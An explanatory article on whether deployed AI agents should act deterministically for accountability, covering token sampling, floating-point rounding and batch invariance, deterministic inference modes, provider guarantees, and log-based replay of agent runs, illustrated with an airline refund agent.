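# Should deployed AI agents act deterministically for the sake of accountability?

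## What determinism and accountability mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools to take actions, such as looking up an order, sending a payment or editing a file, usually over several steps. An agent is deterministic if the same inputs always lead it to the same actions. Most agents now in use are not deterministic, and people disagree about how much that matters. Many argue that nobody can audit an agent, reconstruct its failures or certify it unless it is deterministic. Others reply that an agent needs some randomness to resist opponents, explore several answers and keep one mistake from recurring everywhere.

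Suppose an airline lets an agent decide refund requests. The agent refuses a customer's request, and she complains. An employee then sends the agent the same message about the same order three times, and it approves the refund each time. The airline cannot reproduce the refusal, and the customer wants to know why it happened.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. In the paper's experiments, which ran 15 models five times on each task, agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. This held for models released as late as mid-2026.

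### From tokens to a refusal

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, about three and a half English characters for the model Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, which the company publishes for its customers. Before each token the model computes a score for every token it could write next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

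pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the refund decision depends on a single token, "approve" scores 2.0, "refuse" scores 1.6, and every other token scores too low to matter. At temperature 1, "approve" has a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 widens the gap to 88% versus 12%, and raising it to 2 narrows the gap to 55% versus 45%. The formula is undefined at zero, where by convention the program takes the token with the highest score, so it would always choose "approve" here.

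At any other temperature, the program normally samples, choosing the next token at random according to the probabilities. It draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "approve" if the number is below 0.6. These numbers look random, but the computer calculates them from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same series. If the customer's seed produced 0.83 at this step, she got a refusal, and anyone who reran the agent with that seed and the same probabilities would get one too. Without the seed, the employee draws new numbers on each try. Three approvals in a row happen about one time in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22), so the employee learns very little from three tries about how often the agent refuses.

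An ordinary program around the model, often called a scaffold, turns the model's text into actions. The model writes the name of a tool and some arguments, such as an order number. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), an IBM study of agents that handle compliance alerts and data errors, represents such a run as a list of triples (t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (t_L, a_L, r_L), each containing a tool's name, its arguments and its result. For the refund, the list might contain calls that look up the order, look up the fare rules and record the refusal. The whole sequence, together with the model's own text, is the run's trajectory. Each result feeds into the next step, so one unlucky token early on can change everything after it.

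The scaffold can also make a decision that the model did not. In Khatchadourian's set-up, a small program extracted the decision from the model's text, and if it found no valid decision, it chose the last option on the task's list. The logs did not show which decisions were defaults. An airline with a similar default could refuse a customer even though its model had not decided to.

Companies that sell access to models make few promises that fixing the temperature or seed will make an agent repeatable. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but offered only "mostly deterministic" outputs. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, describes the setting as a best effort, with no guarantee. On some models, customers cannot change the temperature at all. According to Anthropic's release notes, *Claude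 Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer sets any temperature but the default. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error for a GPT-5 model.

### Same inputs, same act

Whether the refund agent is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. If the input is only the prompt, meaning the airline's instructions and the customer's message, then an agent that samples at temperature 1 is not deterministic, because the same prompt can lead to two different outcomes.

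Adding the seed to the list removes sampling as a source of variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that a fixed rule determines the next token once the scores and the state of the random-number generator are given. The agent may still approve on the second run if the order database has changed since the customer wrote, or if a deadline has passed. The scores can also shift slightly depending on which other requests the server is computing, because of the way computers round sums.

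If the list of inputs also includes the tool results, the clock and the server's load, the agent is deterministic, or very nearly so, but so is almost every computer program. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) describes the same effect from the server's side. If the input is the whole batch of requests, the server may compute a fixed function while each user sees answers change. The paper leaves other people's traffic off the list because a user who sends the same prompt twice expects the same answer. A long list makes it easy to call an agent deterministic, but that determinism is hard to use. To reproduce the refusal, the airline would have to restore the old database, reset the clock and recreate the traffic on somebody else's server.

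Qin and colleagues offer a definition that avoids this. They hold fixed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the format in which it stores numbers, and the hardware and software that affect its results. Two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random-number generator must then produce scores that are identical to the last bit, and identical tokens at every position that both runs reach. They deliberately don't hold server load fixed, so it must not affect the results. The definition covers only the model's output. For an agent, the tool results must also be held fixed, and experimenters often do this by simulating the tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), for instance, pairs its 19 tasks with ten deterministic simulated tools, so that any remaining variation comes from the model. Khatchadourian notes that rerunning an agent against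 live data tests something different from rerunning it against frozen tool responses.

"The same action" needs to be defined as carefully as "the same inputs". Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data errors. The final decision agreed across all three runs in 84% of the cases, but the order in which the agent called its tools agreed in only 26%. In three compliance cases, another model called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions. An auditor who cares only whether the customer got her money would consider the first agent fairly repeatable, but an auditor who must check that the agent consulted the fare rules before refusing would not.

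Agreement over a few runs also doesn't establish determinism. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 will give the same answer on all three of three runs 73% of the time, and on all eight of eight runs about 43% of the time.

### Three levels of stability

Exact repetition is the strictest of three goals that Joshi and colleagues distinguish.

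- Bitwise determinism: the output is identical down to the last bit on every run. The customer's refusal would come back letter for letter.
- Distributional reproducibility: single outputs may differ, but their frequencies stay the same across seeds, machines and server loads. An agent that approves 60% of such requests on Monday still approves 60% on Friday.
- Semantic stability: the wording may change, but the meaning or the outcome of the task does not. The customer might receive a differently worded letter each time, and every letter would refuse her.

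Joshi and colleagues rank semantic stability as the weakest of these requirements, but that ranking is doubtful for an agent that makes decisions. The refund agent could have a perfectly stable distribution and still refuse four in ten customers with identical claims, which semantic stability would rule out. Much also depends on who defines "meaning". In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose that the operator define it before the run by listing which properties of a result matter to the next step in the process. Two results count as equivalent if they agree on those properties. For a refund, these might be the decision, the amount and the account, but not the phrasing.

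The definitions also differ on the strictest level. Joshi and colleagues do not allow the model to sample, while Qin and colleagues allow sampling if the state of the random-number generator counts as an input. Under the second definition, an agent can treat two otherwise identical requests differently because their seeds differ, and still repeat either decision on demand.

### Predictability, correctness and explanation

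A deterministic agent can be very hard to predict. Suppose the airline's agent always refuses a customer who writes "I want a refund" and always approves one who writes "please refund me". Its behaviour is fixed, but nobody could foresee it without trying both sentences. Real models show milder versions of this. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models are substantially more sensitive than others to harmless rewording of their instructions. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked the distance between the internal states of two nearly identical runs. The distance shrank while the runs produced the same tokens and grew quickly once a single token differed. The paper compares this pattern to the way chaotic systems are sensitive to their starting point, but its evidence for the comparison is only qualitative.

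Conversely, a random agent can be quite predictable over many requests. If the refund agent approves each of a thousand identical requests with probability 0.6, the airline can expect about 570 to 630 approvals and budget for them, but it cannot tell any one customer whether her request will be approved.

Determinism does not make an agent right, either, since an agent that refuses everybody is perfectly deterministic. Qin and colleagues note that a system can satisfy their own definition of determinism while computing something other than what its model prescribes. But consistency does change the pattern of the errors. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over tasks. If two agents each decide 60% of refund requests correctly, one might get the same 40% wrong every time and score 1, while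 the other gets every request right in three runs out of five and scores 0.04. The airline can find the requests the first agent gets wrong and send them to staff, but it can't do this with the second agent, which could get any request wrong on a given run.

Being able to repeat a decision is also different from being able to explain it. If the airline could rerun the refusal exactly, it would still not know the reason for it. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, all three runs ended in the same decision, but only one included a call to escalate the matter to a human, and the record does not show why the paths diverged. A deterministic agent would have taken the same path all three times, but the reason it took that path would still be unknown. Exact repetition does make some investigations easier, because an investigator can change one fact in the request, rerun it once and see whether the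 decision changes. With a sampling agent, each such comparison takes many runs.

### Who answers for the refusal

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers this to the broader meaning, in which people often use the word as general praise for organisations that behave openly and responsibly.

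In the refund case, the airline would first have to tell the forum, say a consumer tribunal, what happened and why. The tribunal could then question whether the account is adequate and whether the refusal was legitimate. Finally, it could pass judgment and perhaps order the airline to pay. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. Transparency is also insufficient, because the airline could publish all of its agent's logs and still answer to nobody if no particular body had the task of examining them. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which includes steering conduct in advance. Accountability concerns past conduct, although an actor who expects to answer for its conduct will often adjust it beforehand.

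Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. No tribunal can usefully fine the refund agent or dismiss it from office, so the actor has to be one of the parties behind it. The airline wrote the refund policy, a contractor may have built the scaffold, one company trained the model and another may run the servers. When many people contribute to a result, an outsider struggles to work out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One remedy he describes is to treat the organisation as a single actor, answerable for the collective outcome whoever inside it was at fault. He was writing about public bodies, but the approach suits companies just as well. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 American Bar Association article on a British Columbia tribunal that confirmed companies remain liable for the information their chatbots provide. On this view the refusal is the airline's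 conduct, and the airline must explain it. If the fault lies with the contractor or the model's developer, the airline can pursue them separately.

### The argument for determinism, and the reply

The argument for deterministic agents starts from this duty.

1. Someone must answer for what an agent does.
2. To answer for it, they must be able to reconstruct the agent's acts, audit them and test the agent before relying on it.
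3. Reconstruction, auditing and testing all require that the same inputs produce the same act.
4. Therefore agents whose acts someone must answer for should be deterministic.

Practitioners' complaints make the third premise appealing. Qin and colleagues observe that operators cannot study what went wrong with a request if they cannot reproduce it independently of the server's load. Rabanser and colleagues add that varying sequences of actions complicate compliance audits, and they point to flight software and reactor protection as fields that demand deterministic responses. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* argues that when an agent behaves differently from run to run, an automatic test of its output will pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the software. The refund example also raises fairness. If two customers make the same claim and get opposite answers,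 both can ask the airline what distinguished them, and the airline would have difficulty justifying the difference by citing a random number.

Opponents accept that someone must be accountable but reject the third premise. Mandl and colleagues argue that a result can be traced without repeating the model's run, as long as there is a record of the starting point, the steps taken, the checks applied and the reason for accepting the result. Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that forcing a model into one fixed output does harm. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers. They argue, with supporting experiments, that showing only one of these hides the model's uncertainty and its rare dangerous outputs, cuts off alternative lines of reasoning, and lets anyone who finds an exploit repeat it reliably. On this view, an operator should keep good records and let the model's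 choices vary within fixed checks placed around the agent.

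## Why a model answers the same prompt differently, and the cost of preventing it

A model often answers the same prompt differently even when the temperature is set to zero, which removes the random draw. The program still picks the token with the highest score, but the scores shift very slightly from run to run, and occasionally a different token comes out on top. The scores shift because computers round when they add, and the rounding varies with how many other requests the server is handling. Engineers have worked out how to prevent this, but the fix slows the server down and lasts only until someone changes the hardware, the software or the model.

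### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, such as 3.45 × 10³. This lets one format hold both huge and tiny numbers, but addition can lose digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), an article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a format with three significant digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which the format rounds to 1,250.

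Because of this rounding, the order of an addition can change its result. Take 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If the computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first, it gets 10²⁰, since the format has far too few digits to record a tenth next to a number that large. Adding −10²⁰ then leaves 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel, and the total is 0.1:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

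The computer has followed its rules both times. The differences are usually far smaller than this. In another of the article's examples, a short program takes eight numbers whose true total is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. A language model's scores result from long chains of such sums, so their last digits depend on the order in which the chip adds.

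### Other people's requests

Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation for the shifting scores, that a GPU adds partial results in whatever order its processors finish. The GPU programs that compute a model's scores don't add in order of arrival, and running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result every time, down to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same scores twice.

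A busy server almost never receives the same set of requests twice. It processes the requests in progress together as a batch to keep the GPU occupied, and the GPU programs divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a GPU with two processors. If the row is alone in the batch, the processors share it and add it as (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds each one as ((a + b) + c) + d.

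Suppose the four numbers are 0.1, 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 0.1. Their true total is 0.2. When the processors share the row, one processor's sum is 10²⁰ and the other's is −10²⁰, so the total is 0. When one processor adds the whole row from left to right, the total is 0.1. The answer for the same row changes only because of the three other rows.

A GPU program is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the server computes with it. According to Thinking Machines Lab, almost all commercial model servers give varying answers mainly because their programs lack this property and their traffic varies. Servers with other kinds of chip have the same problem. The airline's refund decision could, in principle, depend on how busy the server was when the customer complained. It would not depend on what other customers wrote, because each request's calculation uses only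 its own text.

### From a near-tie to a different text

A change in the last digits of the scores usually has no effect, because one token is well ahead of the others, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly level. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case from two runs of the same question on different machine settings. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the first run therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have".

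Fixing the seed doesn't prevent differences caused by rounding, because the seed controls only the random numbers. Suppose the refund agent writes "approve" whenever its random number is below 0.600. If rounding moves that threshold to 0.598, a seed that produces 0.599 leads to a refusal instead of an approval, even though the prompt is the same.

In the refund example, "approve" led "refuse" by 0.4, a gap that rounding would hardly ever close. But an agent usually writes a lot of text before it acts, and the top candidates for any token in that text can be nearly tied. Once one token differs, the two runs compute every later token from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them amid other traffic. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs disagreed again almost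 at once.

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab gave the large open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the texts. When the lab switched to batch-invariant programs, all 1,000 texts were identical.

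Queens is in New York City, so that first split was harmless. The experiment counted different texts but did not check whether their facts about Feynman conflicted. It shows that temperature zero fails the strictest test of repeatability, but gives little evidence of how often an agent would take a different action.

### Fewer digits, more reversals

The number of digits in the number format affects how often near-ties flip. Of the three common formats, FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 and so need half the memory. BF16 has the fewest significant digits of the three because it uses more of its 16 bits for the exponent than FP16 does. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding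 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same total.

Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test results. They ran four models at temperature zero on twelve machine set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. Its answer length also varied by about 9,200 tokens in BF16. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that doesn't reason at length, varied by only 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

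The competition had 30 problems, so nine points is about three problems. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by about one point. Some variation remained with FP32, both on that set and on a set of programming problems, because extra digits make reversals rarer but the result still depends on the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. They also offer a version called LayerCast, which saves memory by storing the model's weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

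A server can also change the number format. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in BF16 and then in FP16 on the same hardware at temperature zero. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts, depending on the model and the test. For one small model, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 at the point where outputs diverged, with exact ties in about half of these cases, and 5.9 on prompts where the outputs agreed. They point out that an auditor whose copy of a model runs in a different format may be unable to reproduce the logged text, even if each copy always repeats its own output.

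How much this matters depends on the task. When Du and colleagues switched the format, 19% of one model's final answers to grade-school mathematics problems changed between right and wrong. On a set of programming tasks, the same model wrote identical code in 26% of cases, but the code's test result was the same in almost 98%. The share of responses whose text differs can therefore be much larger than the share whose outcome changes. Still, a change in one answer out of five would be serious for an agent that decides refunds.

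Du and colleagues also tried recalculating the model's final layer in FP32 whenever the top two scores were within 0.001 of each other, which happened at about 1% of steps. This raised the share of identical outputs by up to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. It didn't help on some models, or when the server handled eight or more requests at once.

### Making every run add in the same order

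Higher precision makes reversals rarer but does not eliminate them. Repeatable inference means that the same prompt and seed give bit-for-bit the same result, whatever else the server is doing. It requires the server to add the numbers in each request's calculations in the same order every time.

Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the GPU programs for the three operations that add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones). Attention was the hardest. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens and the GPU has four free processors, an ordinary program splits the tokens into four pieces of 250. With a different number of free processors, the pieces would change, and so would the rounding. The batch-invariant program always uses pieces of a fixed size, so 1,000 tokens become three pieces of 256 and one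 of 232, however many processors are free.

The fixed order prevents the program from using the fastest arrangement for each batch. The lab timed a server producing 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each, with a much smaller model than in the Feynman test. The ordinary program took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary program.

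Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (September 2025) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with its two faster attention programs. When SGLang's developers ran each of several prompts 50 times under changing batch conditions, the ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave the same output for each prompt. They call the mode significantly slower and recommend it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's documentation page for its equivalent mode, *Batch Invariance*, still describes it as a beta feature, switched off by default, and warns that it may reduce performance.

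Neither mode requires temperature zero. The example in vLLM's documentation uses a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42, which is also SGLang's default seed. A seed alone may not make sampling repeatable, because an ordinary sampler may assign random numbers differently when the batch changes. SGLang calculates them from each request's own seed, so other requests can't affect them.

#### Checking afterwards

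Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant programs slow down every request to provide a property that few requests need. In one test, an SGLang server with ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh request needed repeatability, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and output fell to 415. At 12 requests per second, the median request took 2.15 seconds in the ordinary mode and 4.64 seconds in the deterministic one.

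Their own system, LLM-42, generates text with the fast programs, then checks it. After a few dozen tokens, it runs them through the same model again in a batch of fixed size, so that the sums always follow the same order. If the check yields the same tokens, the system releases them to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the text before the first token that differs, substitutes the check's token, discards the rest and continues from there. The check also replaces the stored intermediate results from the fast run, since small errors in those could alter later tokens.

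The check usually confirms the text, so LLM-42 recomputes little of it. When every request required repeatability, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens on any workload and under 3% on most. A customer can also request repeatability for a single call. In the eleven-request test, the server produced 911 tokens per second with one repeatable request, about 2% less than with none.

The airline could use this to make its refund decisions repeatable and leave its general chat on the fast path. But it has to choose in advance, because if a customer later complains about a fast-path answer, LLM-42 can't recover the rounding that produced it.

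#### Keeping the batch the same size

Zhao and colleagues keep most of the ordinary GPU programs and control how requests are batched. Most of these programs treat every position in a batch alike, so a request's result doesn't change if the batch size stays the same. CORUN therefore processes each new prompt alone. When generating output, it always uses the same batch size, 256 in their tests, and fills empty places with dummy entries.

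On three large models, CORUN produced between 15% and 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In one comparison, a single step of generating text for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant programs and 32.6 with CORUN. But CORUN was slower than the batch-invariant mode when one request was active and the batch size was above 64, because nearly all the work went into dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues designed it for running large tests and for training. It would be a poor match for an airline's agent overnight if few customers are using it.

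Zhao and colleagues ran a small practical test, with 32 prompts per model, a temperature of 0.6, a fixed seed, and at most eight tokens per answer. The Feynman texts did not diverge until token 103, so matching text over eight tokens would prove little by itself. But the test also compared the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens, which would reveal rounding differences too small to change the text. They also give a mathematical argument that the results must match.

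The slowdown from making a model's output repeatable varies across these measurements. SGLang's developers measured slowdowns as low as 24%, while Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode could cut the rate of output by up to 74%, so the same work would take nearly four times as long. The tests used different models, GPUs and workloads, and each group compared its own system with alternatives.

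### A formal definition, and modes that fall short of it

Qin and colleagues also state their definition of determinism in symbols. On a fixed installation (the same weights, number formats, hardware and software), an execution T is a record of everything the server outputs over some period. For a request r, the definition keeps only that request's part of the record,

view_r(T) = (ℓ₁, y₁), (ℓ₂, y₂), …,

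where ℓᵢ is the exact bit pattern of all the scores at position i, and yᵢ is the token the system wrote there. The system is deterministic if, for any two executions T₁ and T₂ on the same installation, and any two requests r₁ and r₂ with

prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂) and sampler₀(r₁) = sampler₀(r₂),

view_r₁(T₁) and view_r₂(T₂) are identical as far as the shorter one goes. Here sampler₀ is the initial state of the random-number generator, which the seed sets. The two executions may contain completely different requests from other customers.

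The definition allows any temperature because sampler₀ is an input. The same scores and sampler state give the same token and the same next state, and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

Qin and colleagues then tested vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes on two models. They compared scores bit for bit under four changes that occur in normal operation. The server processed the same prompt alone and in batches. It processed a long prompt all at once and in pieces. It calculated scores while generating a text and again when processing the finished text. It also computed the beginning of a prompt afresh and with stored results reused from an earlier request.

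On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched every time, and the fourth, one of SGLang's two, failed almost all of the reading-back comparisons. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four configurations failed some comparisons of every kind.

| Deterministic mode and attention program, on Gemma3-4B | Alone or in a batch | Whole or in pieces | Writing or reading back | Fresh or reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
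| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 matched | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to attention layers that process only a window of recent text. The GPU program applies the window only when the longest request in the batch is long enough to need it, and doing so changes how the program divides up its sums. One customer's long document can therefore change the rounding in another customer's short message, even in a mode built to prevent this.

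A mismatch in these results means that at least one bit differed somewhere in the scores. In most cases the model would still have written the same token, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. vLLM's developers list the models on which they have verified the mode, and the list includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. An operator who needs repeatability should therefore test for it on the exact model and settings in use rather than rely on the mode's name.

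The last two kinds of change matter especially for agents. An agent's text grows with every tool result, and while a tool is running, the server may keep its stored computations for that text or discard them to free memory, in which case it has to process the whole text again. If a mode fails these tests, the agent's next action could depend on whether the server kept the stored computations.

Vosti, the system that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. For a given model and machine, it always arranges each sum the same way. A machine-checked proof covers the part that schedules requests and stores intermediate results, and an automatic analysis covers the GPU programs, but both assume that the compiler and GPU work correctly. Vosti generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. It processes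 prompts more slowly than vLLM or SGLang, and it took longer than SGLang's deterministic modes to complete a simulated agent session.

### Changes that none of these methods covers

All of these guarantees apply to one fixed installation. Qin and colleagues exclude changes to the number format, the GPU programs, the compiler and the hardware. Zhao and colleagues exclude much the same changes, as well as a change in the number of GPUs that share a model. They mention separate work on GPU programs that add numbers in the same tree-shaped order regardless of how many GPUs are used, which would remove that last restriction. No similar fix is available for a new type of chip, and a new version of the model is a different function, so there is no reason to expect the same scores from it.

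Customers often complain months after the event. To rerun its refund agent then, the airline would need the same model weights, software versions, GPU type and settings. After every update to the live server, it would have to keep the previous installation working for as long as anyone might dispute a decision made on it. This is feasible for a company that runs its own model, but a company that rents one is limited to what the provider offers.

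### What the providers promise

Some of the main providers now offer even less control over repeatability than they did in 2023. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for one of its programming interfaces, marks two features as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. One is the best-effort seed setting, and the other is the system fingerprint, a code that identified the configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide that still recommends both, explains that when the fingerprint changes, outputs may differ because OpenAI has altered its systems. Without the fingerprint, a customer whose agent starts to behave differently has one less way to find out why.

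OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer reports finding no way to set a seed in Responses.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a seed setting that, like OpenAI's, is best-effort. Microsoft says that requests with a higher limit on output length are generally less repeatable, even with a seed. That fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that models with long reasoning vary most, since a longer text has more chances for a near-tie.

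According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error if a request sets a temperature, as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already did. On Claude Opus 5.5, customers can't switch off the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, so it writes more text before each action. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, states that it ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. A customer who sets the temperature to zero there may wrongly believe that the model has stopped sampling.

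Providers also retire models. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service two months later. The model's identifier dates it to September 2025, so customers had it for about fourteen months. After that, an airline that had used the model could no longer rerun an old decision on Anthropic's service, even with a seed.

A company that needs repeatable inference today therefore has to run a model whose weights it can download, or find a host that will keep an installation unchanged for it. This makes the service slower and requires maintaining old installations, but the company can still use sampling if it stores the seeds. A stored seed might also help show later that nobody had tampered with the random draw. Even then, only the model's text is repeatable, and the agent's tools and the outside world may have changed since the customer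 first wrote.

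## Reconstructing what an agent did

The argument for deterministic agents rests on the assumption that investigators can reconstruct an agent's acts only if the same inputs produce the same act again. Whether that is true depends on what they want to know. After the refused refund, a tribunal might ask what the agent did, whether it would refuse the customer again, and what made it refuse. A complete record shows what the agent did, even if the model never gives the same answer twice. Investigators have to run the model again to learn whether the refusal would recur, and they usually have to run it many times with something changed to find the cause.

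### Replay from the record

An airline can step through an agent's past run using stored model and tool outputs, without calling the model again. Engineers call this replay, but they often use the same word for running a live model again on the old inputs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for keeping evidence of agents' runs, distinguishes replay from re-execution. Replay in this system is deterministic when it substitutes stored model responses, but re-execution is not guaranteed to be, because the live model may answer differently.

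*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) explains how replay from the record works in ActiveGraph, an open-source program for building agents. During the live run, the program adds every event to a log and never edits earlier entries. Each entry has a number and a time, and identifies the component that produced it and the earlier event that triggered it. When the agent calls the model, the program computes a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, messages, model name, tool descriptions and required output format. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes. The program stores the model's answer under that hash, and each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

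To replay the run, the program executes the agent's ordinary code again. Whenever the code is about to call the model or a tool, the program computes the hash, finds the stored answer and returns it. The replay would again end with a refusal of the customer's request, although the live model might now approve it.

ActiveGraph has two replay modes. In permissive mode, it uses a stored answer where the hash matches and calls the live model where it doesn't, for instance because a developer has edited the prompt. A developer who tests a change to one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run therefore pays for model calls only from step 150 onward. In strict mode, the program compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. An investigator needs strict mode, because a permissive replay can contain answers that the model never gave in the original run.

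A hash alone does not always identify the right stored result. If an agent looks up an order, cancels part of it and looks it up again, the two lookups are identical requests with different results. The debugging method for groups of agents in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore checks a call's position in the run as well as its content. Relying on position alone causes a different problem. In an example from *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), an edited prompt leads an agent to fetch two documents in the opposite order. If the replay program returns stored results in their old order, the agent gets the wrong document each time, and the test fails even though the change was harmless.

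Replay requires some determinism in the scaffold, but not in the model. If the scaffold puts the current time or a random number into a request, the request no longer matches the recorded one. Nakajima therefore requires developers to take times and identifiers from the log. ActiveGraph can't enforce this rule in advance, but strict replay exposes violations. *Repair or Resample?* similarly requires that the ordinary code behave the same way when it receives the recorded answers, and that any outside data it uses be restored or isolated. Engineers know how to meet conditions like these in ordinary software, and reading the log without replaying it doesn't require them.

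Nakajima demonstrates the method on an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs from stored answers gave byte-identical logs. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports a larger test, of a tool called agrepl. The tool places a relay between the agent and the network, records all the traffic, and later returns the recorded replies with the network cut off. All 250 replays, across five workloads, matched their recordings. The median step took 98.3% less time because no model or outside service had to respond.

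These perfect scores are unsurprising, since a program that returns stored answers should return the same answers, but they do show that the recording was complete enough for those workloads. A network relay would miss anything that stays on the agent's own machine, such as reads of a local file or the clock.

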